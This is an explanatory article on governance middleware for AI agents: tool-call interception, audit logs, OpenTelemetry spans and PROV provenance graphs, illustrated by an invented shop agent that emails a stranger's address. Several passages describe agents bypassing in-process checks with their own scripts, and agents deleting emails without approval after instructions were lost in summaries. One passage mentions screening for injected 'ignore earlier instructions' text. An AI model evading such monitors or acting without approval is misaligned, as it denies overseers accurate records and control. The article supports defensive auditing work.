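# Can AI governance middleware make agents' internal states transparent and their decisions traceable?

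## What is AI governance middleware, and what does it promise to show?

AI governance middleware is software that sits between an AI agent and the tools the agent uses, such as a database, an email account or a payment service. It checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules, allows or blocks the action, and records the event. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces answers, an agent can send an email or move money by mistake, so its actions need to be checked before they happen. Companies that make the software usually promise that it will control agents and also make them transparent and their decisions traceable.

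An agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which engineers call the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as Agent = Model + Harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic's documentation likewise describes Claude Code, its coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the model as a learned function, y = f(c), from a context to an output. The harness runs between model calls, executes tool calls and manages the agent's memory. It calls the model in a loop until the task ends, which may take a handful of steps or thousands.

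### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails, and the agent needs to find out where a parcel is. The harness first assembles a prompt by combining the standing instructions with the history of the run, which it may select from or compress (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026). The model then outputs a request in a fixed format that gives the name of the shipping tool and an order number. The model only produces text, so the tool doesn't run until the harness carries out the request.

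The middleware intercepts the request before it reaches the shipping service. It checks the request against policy and returns one of the three results that Microsoft's *Securing MCP* lists: allow, deny, or require approval. It also writes an entry in its record. If the result is "allow", the shipping service runs the query, the harness adds the answer to the next prompt, and the model runs again.

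The governance layer can sit in more than one place. *Securing MCP* puts Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit between the agent's client software and the tool servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting the two). Siddique (2026), who created the toolkit, presents it in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* as a plug-in that runs in the same process as the harness and, by his figure, adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per check. The placement affects how independent the layer is. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, want the layer outside the agent. They class checks inside the agent's own process as self-regulation, because an agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them.

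They also explain why one piece of software should both check and record actions. An instruction in the prompt ("never send customer data without approval") makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one. Ordinary access permissions can stop an action, but they don't account for what came before it. A database read and an outgoing email are each harmless alone, but the read followed by the email may be a leak. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action breaks the rule. This check needs the history of the run. That history, recorded in order, is a trace. A trace that an organisation keeps as evidence, together with the approvals and policy decisions, is an audit trail.

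### An email with the wrong address in it

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. The shop's agent goes through seven steps:

1. It receives a complaint from a customer about a late parcel.
2. It reads the customer's record.
3. It queries the shipping service.
4. It drafts a reply.
5. A policy check blocks the draft.
6. The agent redrafts the reply, and a human employee approves it.
7. The agent sends the email, which discloses another customer's address.

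The outline comes from *Auditable Agents* by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026). They imagine an office agent whose email is found the next day to contain information the agent should not have disclosed. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The approval at step 6 does not answer these questions. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one more step that can fail, since a reviewer with too much context and too little time may approve the draft without checking it properly.

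The shop's manager would probably also ask why the agent put a stranger's address in the letter. Nian and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside. They think an audit should cover actions that bear on policy, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, and does not need "every latent model state". That limit is defensible for an audit, but it covers less than much of the advertising promises.

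### What "internal state" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people use "internal state" to mean different things. One is the system state, which is everything the harness holds and can copy exactly. In the example, this covers the prompts, the customer's record, the shipping service's reply, the rejected draft, and the permissions under which the agent ran. Another is the written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before its answer or action. In the example, the model might write a few sentences about which address to quote before drafting the reply. A third is the model state, which consists of activations, the numbers the neural network computes while it produces each token (a word or a piece of one). In the notation y = f(c), the context c is system state, the written reasoning is part of the output y, and the model state is computed inside f.

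The only information that automatically passes through the middleware is part of the system state, namely the tool requests and results, which cross the boundary where the middleware sits. Prompts and memory stay in the harness, but they are stored text, so the harness can send exact copies. Written reasoning reaches the middleware only if the model's provider releases it and the developer forwards it. The middleware then has an exact copy of the text, but researchers dispute how well such text reflects the computation that produced the action. Activations never reach the middleware, because they stay on the processors that run the model, often in another company's data centre, and the harness receives only tokens.

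This gap is hard to avoid because of how agent software is usually divided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning entirely to the model, and tool execution, memory and logging to the harness. The logging therefore happens outside the model, while the reasoning that many buyers hope to log happens inside it.

### Transparency, traceability, auditability, accountability

Product descriptions often use transparency, traceability, auditability and accountability together, as if having one meant having the others. Transparency means that people with an interest in the agent can find out what it is and what it does. Traceability means that someone can start from a single action and follow recorded links back to the inputs, steps and people behind it. Auditability means that there is enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what happened. Accountability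 means that a person or organisation has to answer for the outcome and may face consequences.

The shop could easily have transparency without traceability. A screen in the support office could show every step of every run as it happens, such as reading a record, sending a query or sending an email, so that anyone could watch the agent work. But when the complaint about the address came in, nobody would be able to tell where the address came from, because the screen would show what each step did without showing what information it used. Nian and colleagues describe the same weakness in agent traces generally, where an investigator has to infer which steps depended on which.

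If the shop adds those links, the address leads back to the shipping service's reply and the email becomes traceable, but an outsider may still be unable to judge it. If the log omits the blocked draft and the retry, the auditor sees only a database query and an email, and cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the rule. If the shop's own staff can edit the log, the auditor has little reason to believe it. Open-source software projects have a related problem with contributions written by AI agents. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that a project may have detailed records of how an agent produced its code, while reviewers still have to work out for themselves what evidence the project's rules require.

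A complete and protected record would make the shop's agent auditable. It would show, for example, that a named employee approved the letter with the wrong address already in it. Whether anything then happens to the employee or the shop depends on contracts, regulators and courts. In *Governing AI Agents*, an article on what the law of agency can teach about AI, Kolt (2025) notes that monitoring in general identifies problems but doesn't penalise or prevent them.

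Nian and colleagues use "accountable" differently. They count a system as accountable once an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility, and they conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That conclusion follows almost directly from their definition, but it is less secure if accountability includes consequences. A rule that made the shop liable for whatever its agent sends would need little evidence beyond the email, which the recipient already has. Records would matter more for dividing the blame between the shop, the shipping company and the maker of the model.

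### Decision provenance, before there were agents

The idea of recording how an automated decision came about is older than language-model agents. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) discusses smart cities and connected devices, where one company's sensor feeds another company's predictive model and the prediction triggers an action somewhere else. A faulty sensor reading can cause disruption further along the chain, and usually nobody can see the whole chain because visibility stops where data passes from one organisation to the next. Scientists already record the provenance of their data (its origin, movements and processing steps) so that others can reproduce their results. *Decision Provenance* proposes doing the same for decisions, by recording the "chains of inputs to, the nature of, and the flow-on effects from" them.

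The article bases its case for decision provenance on what the law requires. Only people and organisations can be held accountable, so the first task is to establish which of them was behind a decision and who owes whom an explanation. That "may or may not" require examining the technology's inner workings. The article says legal transparency usually concerns the entities involved, what is happening with data in broad terms, and the risks of using the system. A record of data flow provides much of this information, and inspecting the algorithm provides rather little. Once the record has identified the component at fault, investigators can examine that component, and the article presents decision provenance as a complement to research on the models themselves.

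Early work also included rule enforcement. In 2016, Singh and other colleagues published a paper on "policy-driven middleware" for the Internet of Things. The 2018 article takes from it the idea that software could block a data flow that breaks a policy set in advance.

The argument only partly applies to agents. In a chain of sensors and services, much of the work is finding the component that failed. In the shop's agent, a single component, the model, makes most of the choices. If the shipping service returned the wrong customer's address at step 3, a provenance record could identify the source of the error. But if both addresses were in the prompt and the model used the wrong one, the record could trace the error only as far as the model. Singh and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit for people. Employees' intentions are hard to capture by technical means, so someone would have to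 write them down.

### The stronger claim now made for agents

Makers of agent software have made broader claims. Siddique writes that the Agent Governance Toolkit's "Decision BOM" (for bill of materials, a manufacturer's list of parts) can "reconstruct the complete decision lineage for any agent action". The contents he lists are more limited: the agent's trust score at the time, the policies checked and their outcomes, the sequence of actions that led up to the decision, a tamper-evident record of governance events, and a completeness score, which is included because some of the evidence may be missing. Nothing on the list concerns what happened inside the model. "Decision" can mean the middleware's decision to allow an action or the model's selection of that action, and the product documents the first in detail. Siddique's post also includes a disclaimer that the toolkit does not guarantee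 compliance with any particular regulation.

Other sources make the claim about reasoning itself. A page from the software company Kore.ai, updated in September 2026, is titled *How to make AI agent reasoning visible and auditable*. *Traccia* (2026), which describes another governance platform, warns that without a detailed trace "the reasoning behind the action becomes impossible to retrieve". The warning may well be right, but it does not follow that a trace makes the reasoning retrievable.

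*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that agents keep decision journals that include reasoning traces. Its example is a customer-service email agent, which the paper stresses is an illustration and not an empirical evaluation. The sample log records the start and completion of the call to the model, along with the model's name. It also includes a written reason for requesting human approval at that point, which is that the email had been generated and the rule required approval after that step. The log contains nothing about why the email said what it did.

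Kolt offers a more careful version of the optimistic view. A person who delegates work always knows less about it than whoever carries it out, and with human agents the gap is hard to close. Software agents can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, so their actions are "arguably more transparent and legible than those of human agents". He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that a self-driving car will probably leave a better record of an accident than human memory does. Developers also know the architecture and the training data, have access to the model's "internal monologue", and can run experiments on an agent that nobody could run on an employee.

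He qualifies much of this himself. Agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary supervision. They are also black boxes in two ways. When he wrote, attempts to reverse-engineer language models dealt mainly with toy versions, and outsiders had little information about how the leading companies designed and tested their systems. In a footnote, he adds that the monologue may grow too long for a user to follow and may not reflect how the agent operates.

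Most of Kolt's advantages belong to the model's developer. The shop in the example rents its model. It can log every tool call and perhaps some of the written reasoning, but it cannot access the training data or experiment on the model's internals.

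## What does the layer record, and which questions can the record settle?

How much an auditor learns from a log of tool calls depends on when the layer intercepts each call and which details it records, and products differ widely on both.

### From a proposed call to a record

At step 7 of the shop's run, the model proposes to send the email. The call's arguments, the details it passes to the tool, are the recipient, subject line and body. Aegis, Nian and colleagues' example of a governance layer, first extracts all the text from these arguments. It scans the text for signs of risk and evaluates the operator's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision.

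The layer has to check a call's arguments because a tool's name rarely shows whether the call is harmful. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a similar gateway for agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program should run. The command may be routine when the number is five, but it shuts the program down when the number is zero. The gateway therefore sends the policy engine the arguments, along with details of the agent, user, tool and session. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all control which tools an agent can use but do not check argument values by default.

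Checking every call appears to add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and about 23 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, whereas a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Siddique's figure for Microsoft's toolkit is much lower, probably because the toolkit runs inside the harness's process, while Aegis makes a network request for each check.

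The accuracy figures need more caution. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). But the attacks were hand-picked, and two of the three people who wrote the Aegis paper also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, the true miss rate could still be about 6%, and real attackers adapt to the rules they face. At the same false-alarm rate, an agent that made 10,000 harmless calls a day would have 120 of them flagged. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

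Some layers only receive logs after the calls have finished. Kaptein and colleagues call this retrospective mode and point out that it can raise an alarm but cannot prevent anything. An organisation that uses another company's agent may have no alternative, because that company may provide logs without letting anyone intercept the calls.

### What a useful record contains

The fields below combine what Nian and colleagues, Shah and Kathrotia, and Microsoft include in their designs, filled in for the shop's email.

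| Field | Entry for the email | What an auditor can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:31 | Whether the approval came before the sending |
| Agent and user | Support agent, acting for the complaints desk | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Tool and arguments | Email tool, with recipient, subject and full text | What left the shop |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Whether the action took effect |
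| Sources of the input | Customer's record, shipping service's reply | Where the address could have come from |
| Policy, version and decision | Outgoing-mail rule, version 12, allow | Whether the layer applied the rule then in force |
| Approval | Name of the employee and the draft approved | Whether someone approved this text |
| Delegation | None | Whether another agent passed on the task |
| Run and step identifiers | Run 4471, step 7 | Which other events belong to the same run |

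Actual specifications can require much less. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the Agent Governance Toolkit, requires a basic entry to contain the time, event type, agent, action and decision. In an extended entry, the approver, the policy version and a hash of the arguments are optional. An entry can therefore meet the specification by showing only that the support agent sent an email at 14:06 and that the layer allowed it. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, would let an auditor confirm that a given text was the one sent, but not recover the text from the hash.

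The draft also requires that recording never delay the agent. When the queue of events waiting for export is full (at 1,024 events by default), the software discards the oldest and counts how many it has lost. The auditor then knows how many events are missing but not what they were.

### Spans as the common format

Many of these products store their records as spans, the basic unit of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. A span describes one operation by its name, start and end times, status and attributes (details specific to that kind of operation). It also includes the identifier of the trace it belongs to and, usually, of the span that started it, so the spans of a run form a tree. In the shop, the top span would cover the whole complaint, with a span below it for each call to the model or to a tool.

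OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one kind of span for calls in which a model returns an answer or requests a tool call. The span's name consists of the operation and the model, and its attributes can include the messages themselves. In an example from OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". The request and the result share an identifier, so a reader can match them.

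These conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), recent releases added conventions for MCP and document retrieval, and the whole set still had "Development" status in May 2026. Two products that advertise OpenTelemetry support may therefore record different things.

*Traccia* shows how a product builds on the format. The developer adds one line of code at startup, and the software modifies the client libraries for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers so that each model call also produces a span with the model's name, token count and duration. Developers can also mark their own functions for tracing. A server collects the spans, arranges them as a graph of the run, and checks them against limits on, for example, spending and error rates.

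The paper, written by the company behind the platform, illustrates this with an assistant that recommends whether to approve loans. Before the model receives an application, one check looks for attempts at manipulation, such as an instruction to ignore earlier ones, and stops the request if it finds one. Another check masks personal details but lets the request continue. After the model makes its recommendation, the software attaches the risk class and hashes of the input and output to the span. A compliance officer can then review the trace and approve or reject the recommendation, and the platform stores the decision with the officer's identity and comments.

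Readers of such a record need to know how the platform produced it. *Traccia* also describes a detector that examines completed spans and can label one "block". This detector runs too late to stop the operation, so "block" in the record may mean that the software prevented something or only that it found a violation afterwards. Masking protects customers' privacy, but if the shop masked postal addresses before storing its traces, its record would lack the detail that the complaint is about.

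### Five conditions for a verdict

To decide what a record must contain, Nian and colleagues start from the conclusion an auditor needs to reach. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on a property of the record:

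- Action recoverability (for s) means that an auditor can reconstruct each relevant action. Nian and colleagues measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and, for those that do, the average share of the necessary fields that survive.
- Lifecycle coverage (for c) means that the record includes the phases around an action, such as blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. The measures are the share of phases observed and the amount of activity missing, because one missing phase may be a single step or a thousand.
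- Policy checkability (for ν) is the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record.
- Responsibility attribution (for r) is the share of actions whose chain of responsibility the auditor can follow all the way back to whoever started the task.
- Evidence integrity (for σ) is a scale that runs from no protection to digitally signed entries.

Suppose that four actions matter in the shop's run: reading the customer's record, querying the shipping service, approving the draft and sending the email. The log contains the three tool calls but not the approval, so it covers three quarters of the actions. Suppose also that reconstructing a call requires its name, time, arguments and result, but the log has only the name and time. Each logged call then has half the necessary fields. A dashboard that counted only logged calls would not show the missing approval or the missing fields.

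Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable when every measure reaches a threshold chosen for the deployment. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so a company could pass by setting them low. They also say they have not formally proved that their list of measures is complete. The framework is mainly useful for finding gaps, since a record can do well on one measure and fail on another.

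### Three policies and a thin log

An auditor may find that a policy was followed, that it was violated, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues call the last result "undecidable", written ⊥, and prove a sufficient condition for it when the policy is structural, meaning a rule that a machine can check. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and S the set of steps whose records could help to decide it. If any field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, the result is ⊥, because deciding the policy requires every field in F. Adding entries can change the result only if some of them contain the missing field.

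Suppose the shop has three policies and a log that contains only the names of tools and the times of calls.

| Policy | Fields it requires | Missing from the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Tool, time, approval, draft approved | Approval and draft | Undecidable |
| No outside call after reading protected data | Tool, time, type of data read, destination of the call | Type of data and destination | Undecidable |
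| Approved tools only | Tool | Nothing | Decidable |

The log can settle only one of the three policies, however many entries it holds. Recording each approval together with the approved draft would settle a second. The policy on protected data would remain undecidable, because the name of the database tool does not show whether the agent read an order number or a home address.

Nian and colleagues say that the proposition "is not a deep result". Most of the work is deciding which fields a policy requires, which can depend on the run. If the shop's agent had used only tools that never contact the outside, their names would be enough to show that it made no outside call, whatever data it had read. Even with all the required fields, the verdict can be wrong. The log can show whether the agent used only approved tools if it contains every call, but if the agent bypassed the layer with its own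 script, the log would still show compliance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks in the agent framework may miss some execution paths, and describes covering them with controls on the processes and resources that tools use.

After an employee approves a draft, the agent may retry, restart after a crash or hand the job to another agent. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a single approval could then authorise the same action several times. The cited researchers prevented this by counting how often each approval had been used. A record that showed "approved: yes" beside each of three emails would not reveal that the employee had approved only one.

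Even a record that showed whether all three policies were followed might not identify what went wrong in the shop. The agent used approved tools, and an employee approved the text. Taken literally, the policy on protected data would forbid any reply after the agent had read the customer's record, so the shop would presumably allow emails addressed to that customer. The email that contained the stranger's address went to the right customer, so it would fall under this exception. It broke the rule that the shop should not disclose one customer's details to another. Applying that rule requires interpreting the text, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. A person could still find the wrong address quickly by comparing the stored text with the customer's record.

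### Rules that depend on the path

Two of the shop's policies concern the order of events. Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies and list the information each requires. Three depend only on the agent's registration and settings, such as whether anyone has changed its definition since registration, and the layer can check them before the run starts. The other five depend on the agent's path, the steps it has taken so far. Ordinary access permissions don't take those steps into account.

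Kaptein and colleagues propose that the layer keep a short summary of the history so that it doesn't have to reread all of it at each step. The summary could include, for example, the most sensitive data read so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps taken. One of their policies scores any outside message by dividing the sensitivity of the most sensitive data read by the highest level on the scale. If the shop rates a customer's record as 4 out of 5 and the agent reads it, any later outside email scores 0.8.

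The combined score, v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one policy, where each p is the score from one policy. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The multiplication assumes that the violations are independent. If the same database read triggers both policies, the true probability may be nearer 0.8.

This kind of summary is enough to decide whether to allow the next action, but an auditor will also want to know which step raised the score. Kaptein and colleagues therefore have the layer store the full path with each decision, along with the proposed action and the shared facts about other agents. They require policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can recalculate it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

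A test on existing logs suggests that they often lack the necessary history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor that checks rules about the order and timing of events. In Shah and Kathrotia's summary, the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

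The logs came from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of research test runs, and companies' own logs may be better. Every OpenTelemetry span has a start and end time by definition, so a company that used OpenTelemetry would at least have timestamps. Approvals are harder to find, partly because people often give them in conversation. The same study examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything. None of the 26 tools was an approval tool, but in 52.5% of the runs the user gave explicit permission in a message before the change. A log of tool calls would omit those approvals, even though the harness had the text.

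Timestamps matter even when the order of events is known. On logs the researchers wrote for the test, the monitor's verdict on the same series of actions changed with the time between them. A shop would need timestamps for the same reason if its approvals expired after an hour.

### What the harness loses between calls

A log of tool calls also misses what the harness does to the agent's information between calls. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, identify eight points at which the harness moves information:

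- reading a tool's result;
- assembling the prompt;
- shortening the history;
- writing to long-term memory;
- merging memories;
- acting on the outside world;
- undoing earlier steps;
- delegating to another agent.

At any of these points the harness may let in unchecked content, lose something while rewriting it, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

The clearest evidence concerns compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long run the harness replaces older messages with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these summaries keep users' instructions, such as not to delete any emails until the user confirms. The summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In an experiment with an inbox, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before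 it. Extracting the instructions separately and attaching them to the summary preserved more than 90% of them.

An auditor whose log contained only the user's original message and the deletion would think that the agent had disobeyed. If the harness had also recorded what went into the summary and what came out, the auditor could see that the model no longer had the instruction when it acted. A record of system state can therefore partly explain why an agent did something, by showing what was and was not in the model's context. It cannot show that the model would have obeyed the instruction if the summary had kept it.

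Merging memories can lose information about where a claim came from. In the shop, a customer's remark that "your colleague said refunds don't need approval" might become a stored rule about refunds. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, the merged memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use, and the agent later treated the claim as more authoritative than its source justified. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

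A step can also affect later decisions after it has been undone. To save time, the server that runs the model may keep intermediate results for text it has already processed (the KV cache). In 25 of 63 cases that Shah and Kathrotia cite, results left over from an abandoned branch of a run changed a later decision, even though the prompt no longer contained the abandoned text. In such cases, an exact copy of the prompt would not fully record what the model had worked from. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session's cache open after the harness has abandoned a step.

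The proposed remedy is for the harness to write a record at each of the eight points. The record includes identifiers and hashes for inputs and outputs, labels for source and sensitivity, the approvals in force and the checks performed. Software can do most of the checks by simple comparison, such as confirming that a summary still contains an order number. Checking whether a paraphrased instruction was preserved requires another call to a model.

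They tested this on 240 runs, planting a fault in half of them. Their full record caught 118 of the 120 faults and raised no false alarms. A baseline that used OpenTelemetry's AI spans caught 28 and flagged 42 of the harmless runs, mostly because it had no lasting record of approvals. A log of only tool calls caught 20. Without model calls, writing a record took about 12 to 82 microseconds, depending on the type of transfer, and the average record was 524 bytes.

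Most of the gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers planted faults at the same points where their records collect information. A log with no field for the server's cache cannot reveal a fault there. The experiment shows that the missing fields can be collected with little overhead and are useful when such faults occur, but not how often the faults occur in practice. Shah and Kathrotia say that live systems still need testing.

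### Following a task through several agents

The shop has one agent, but larger organisations may have several that pass work to one another. Nian and colleagues describe a case where agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only B's call, an auditor can see which agent made the call but not that A began the task or how the add-on was chosen. They count attribution as complete only when the record leads from the component that acted back to the person or system that started the task. If one link in a chain of five is missing, attribution is incomplete, although the auditor may still learn something from the other four.

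Aegis records the immediate actor and the session but not the full chain of delegation. To fill this gap, Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record each handover: the task, where its inputs came from, the permissions passed on and the result returned. In Microsoft's draft, the chain of delegation is optional in the Decision BOM. The completeness score counts only the five required items, which are the agent's identity, its trust score, the rules evaluated, the type of action and the outcome, so a Decision BOM can score 100% without recording who passed the task to the agent.

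Some violations span more than one agent's run. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers and its traders from sharing information about pending deals. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the advisory agent ends up with restricted information from both sides. Neither agent's log shows the breach by itself, so the layer has to keep shared records of what each agent has read, and an auditor has to connect events across both runs.

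## How does a log become a graph of a decision?

To trace the stranger's address, the shop's manager needs to know which step used which information. A plain log does not show this. A provenance graph adds those links by turning the data, actions and actors in the log into nodes and joining them with edges with fixed meanings, such as "used" or "generated".

### The PROV standard

Many provenance systems build on PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, describe its three classes of node:

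- An entity is a piece of data, such as a customer's record or an email.
- An activity is a process that uses or produces data, such as a database query.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. PROV used the word long before AI agents existed, and in its sense the employee who approves a letter is also an agent.

The main edges between these nodes are:

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
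|---|---|---|
| used | An activity took an entity as input | The query used an order number |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The query generated the shipping reply |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity's content came from another's | A summary came from a report |
| wasInformedBy | One activity received information from another | A tool acted on a model's answer |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent was responsible for an activity | The employee carried out the approval |
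| wasAttributedTo | An agent was responsible for an entity | The draft came from the support agent |

These edges all point from the later item to the earlier one, or to whoever was responsible, so an investigator can start at the email and follow the edges back to its origins.

PROV has no specific classes for prompts or model calls. Souza and colleagues at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories, add them as subclasses of PROV's classes. An AI agent becomes a type of PROV agent, and each tool execution and each model call becomes an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. If a tool acts on that response, an edge links the tool execution to the model call. To capture this, a developer adds a line of code above each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper, which also records the provider and settings such as temperature (how much randomness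 the model uses).

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, and another program scores them. An agent then asks GPT-4o which setting to use. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one bad choice can affect the layers above it, and a print can have thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer can ask:

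- Which data led to this decision, back to the first sensor reading?
- What were the prompt and the response when the agent made a surprising decision at layer 2?
- Where did the faulty data originate, and which later results did it affect?

The software answers the first two by following edges backwards. For the third, it goes back to the origin and then forward to the affected layers. Another of their sample queries, for "the reasoning behind the decision", returns the scores, the control results and the model's response. Those are the inputs to the decision and the text the model wrote about it, which may not be the reasons. The evaluation was preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They did not measure how often a query leads to the true cause of an error.

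### The email as a graph

The table below shows the shop's run as a small PROV graph. Each row is one activity, and each item in the last three columns is a node linked to that activity by an edge. For brevity, the table omits the final policy check and the model calls that only chose the next tool.

| Step | Activity | Used | Generated | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Record lookup | Complaint | Customer's record | Support agent |
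| 3 | Shipping query | Customer's record | Shipping reply | Support agent |
| 4 | First model call | Complaint, customer's record, shipping reply | First draft | Support agent |
| 5 | Policy check | First draft, outgoing-mail rule | Block notice | Governance layer |
| 6 | Second model call | Complaint, customer's record, shipping reply, first draft, block notice | Second draft | Support agent |
| 6 | Approval | Second draft | Approval record | Employee |
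| 7 | Sending | Second draft, approval record | Email | Support agent |

The graph has 19 nodes (nine entities, seven activities and three agents) and 29 edges. Suppose that the shipping reply listed two parcels from the same delivery round. The customer's parcel was still at the depot, and another customer's was on its way to 14 Mill Lane. The email told the customer that the parcel was on its way to 14 Mill Lane. An investigator can trace the address in four moves:

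1. The sending step generated the email from the second draft, which already contains the address.
2. The second model call generated that draft from five entities. A text search finds the address in two of them, the first draft and the shipping reply.
3. The first model call generated the first draft from three entities, and only the shipping reply contains the address.
4. The shipping query generated the shipping reply, and the address appears in nothing that the query used. The address therefore entered the run from the shipping service.

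The investigator now knows two things that the plain log did not show, that the customer's record was not the source and that the address was in the letter before the policy check. The shop could ask the shipping company to return one parcel at a time.

The method depends on the stored content as well as the edges. If the shop had kept only hashes, the investigator could have followed the same route but not searched the texts for the address. The search also worked only because the model copied the address word for word. If the letter had said "the house beside the old mill", someone would have had to judge whether that phrase came from the shipping reply. The graph also doesn't show why the model quoted the wrong parcel when the right one was in the same reply.

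### Influence is not support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on such graphs. It distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it, since a single "led to" edge would confuse the two. It calls the whole graph of a run its execution provenance. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the graph that covers whether the evidence supports the agent's claims and actions.

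Their graph has nine relations:

| Relation | When it holds | Example from the shop | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | The shipping reply was in the prompt | Log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The model call produced the draft | Log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected phone number overwrote the old one | Log, if the store keeps versions |
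| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The block caused the redraft | Log, if the harness reacts automatically; otherwise a rerun |
| Depend-on | Without the item, the step would have gone differently | See the voucher below | Rerun or information-flow tracking |
| Derive | One text is a copy, summary or other transformation of another | The address in the draft came from the shipping reply | Comparison of the texts |
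| Support | One text gives sufficient grounds for a claim or action | "Held at depot" supports "your parcel has not left the depot" | Judgement |
| Contradict | Two texts cannot both be true | "Delivered" and "held at depot", for the same parcel and time | Judgement |
| Invalidate | Later information, at least as authoritative, makes an item unusable | A tracking correction cancels an earlier claim | Judgement |

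PROV already has Use, Generate and Derive, and weaker versions of four others. It has no counterpart to Support or Contradict because it records how data was produced and doesn't compare the content of two texts.

Suppose the shipping reply also carried a notice about storm delays in the north, and the second draft offered the customer a £10 voucher. The customer lives in the south, and the shop gives vouchers only to customers affected by a storm. The log shows that the notice was in the prompt, so the Use edge holds. If the shop reruns the step without the notice and the voucher disappears, Depend-on holds as well. There is no Derive edge, because the offer doesn't restate anything in the notice. There is no Support edge either, because the notice, read alongside the shop's rule, gives no grounds for this voucher. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of case, where an input influences a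 decision without justifying it, as one of the two on which people labelling traces most often disagree.

The address shows a different mismatch. The sentence about 14 Mill Lane derives from the shipping reply, but the reply does not support it, because the line it came from was about someone else's parcel. A reviewer who saw only "source: shipping reply" might well accept the sentence.

Evidence tracing keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edges and drops the other five relations. It also adds "candidate" links where content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim. In Wang and colleagues' example with twenty edges, the resulting evidence view keeps seven and adds four candidates. Different runs can produce the same evidence view, so nobody can reconstruct a run from it.

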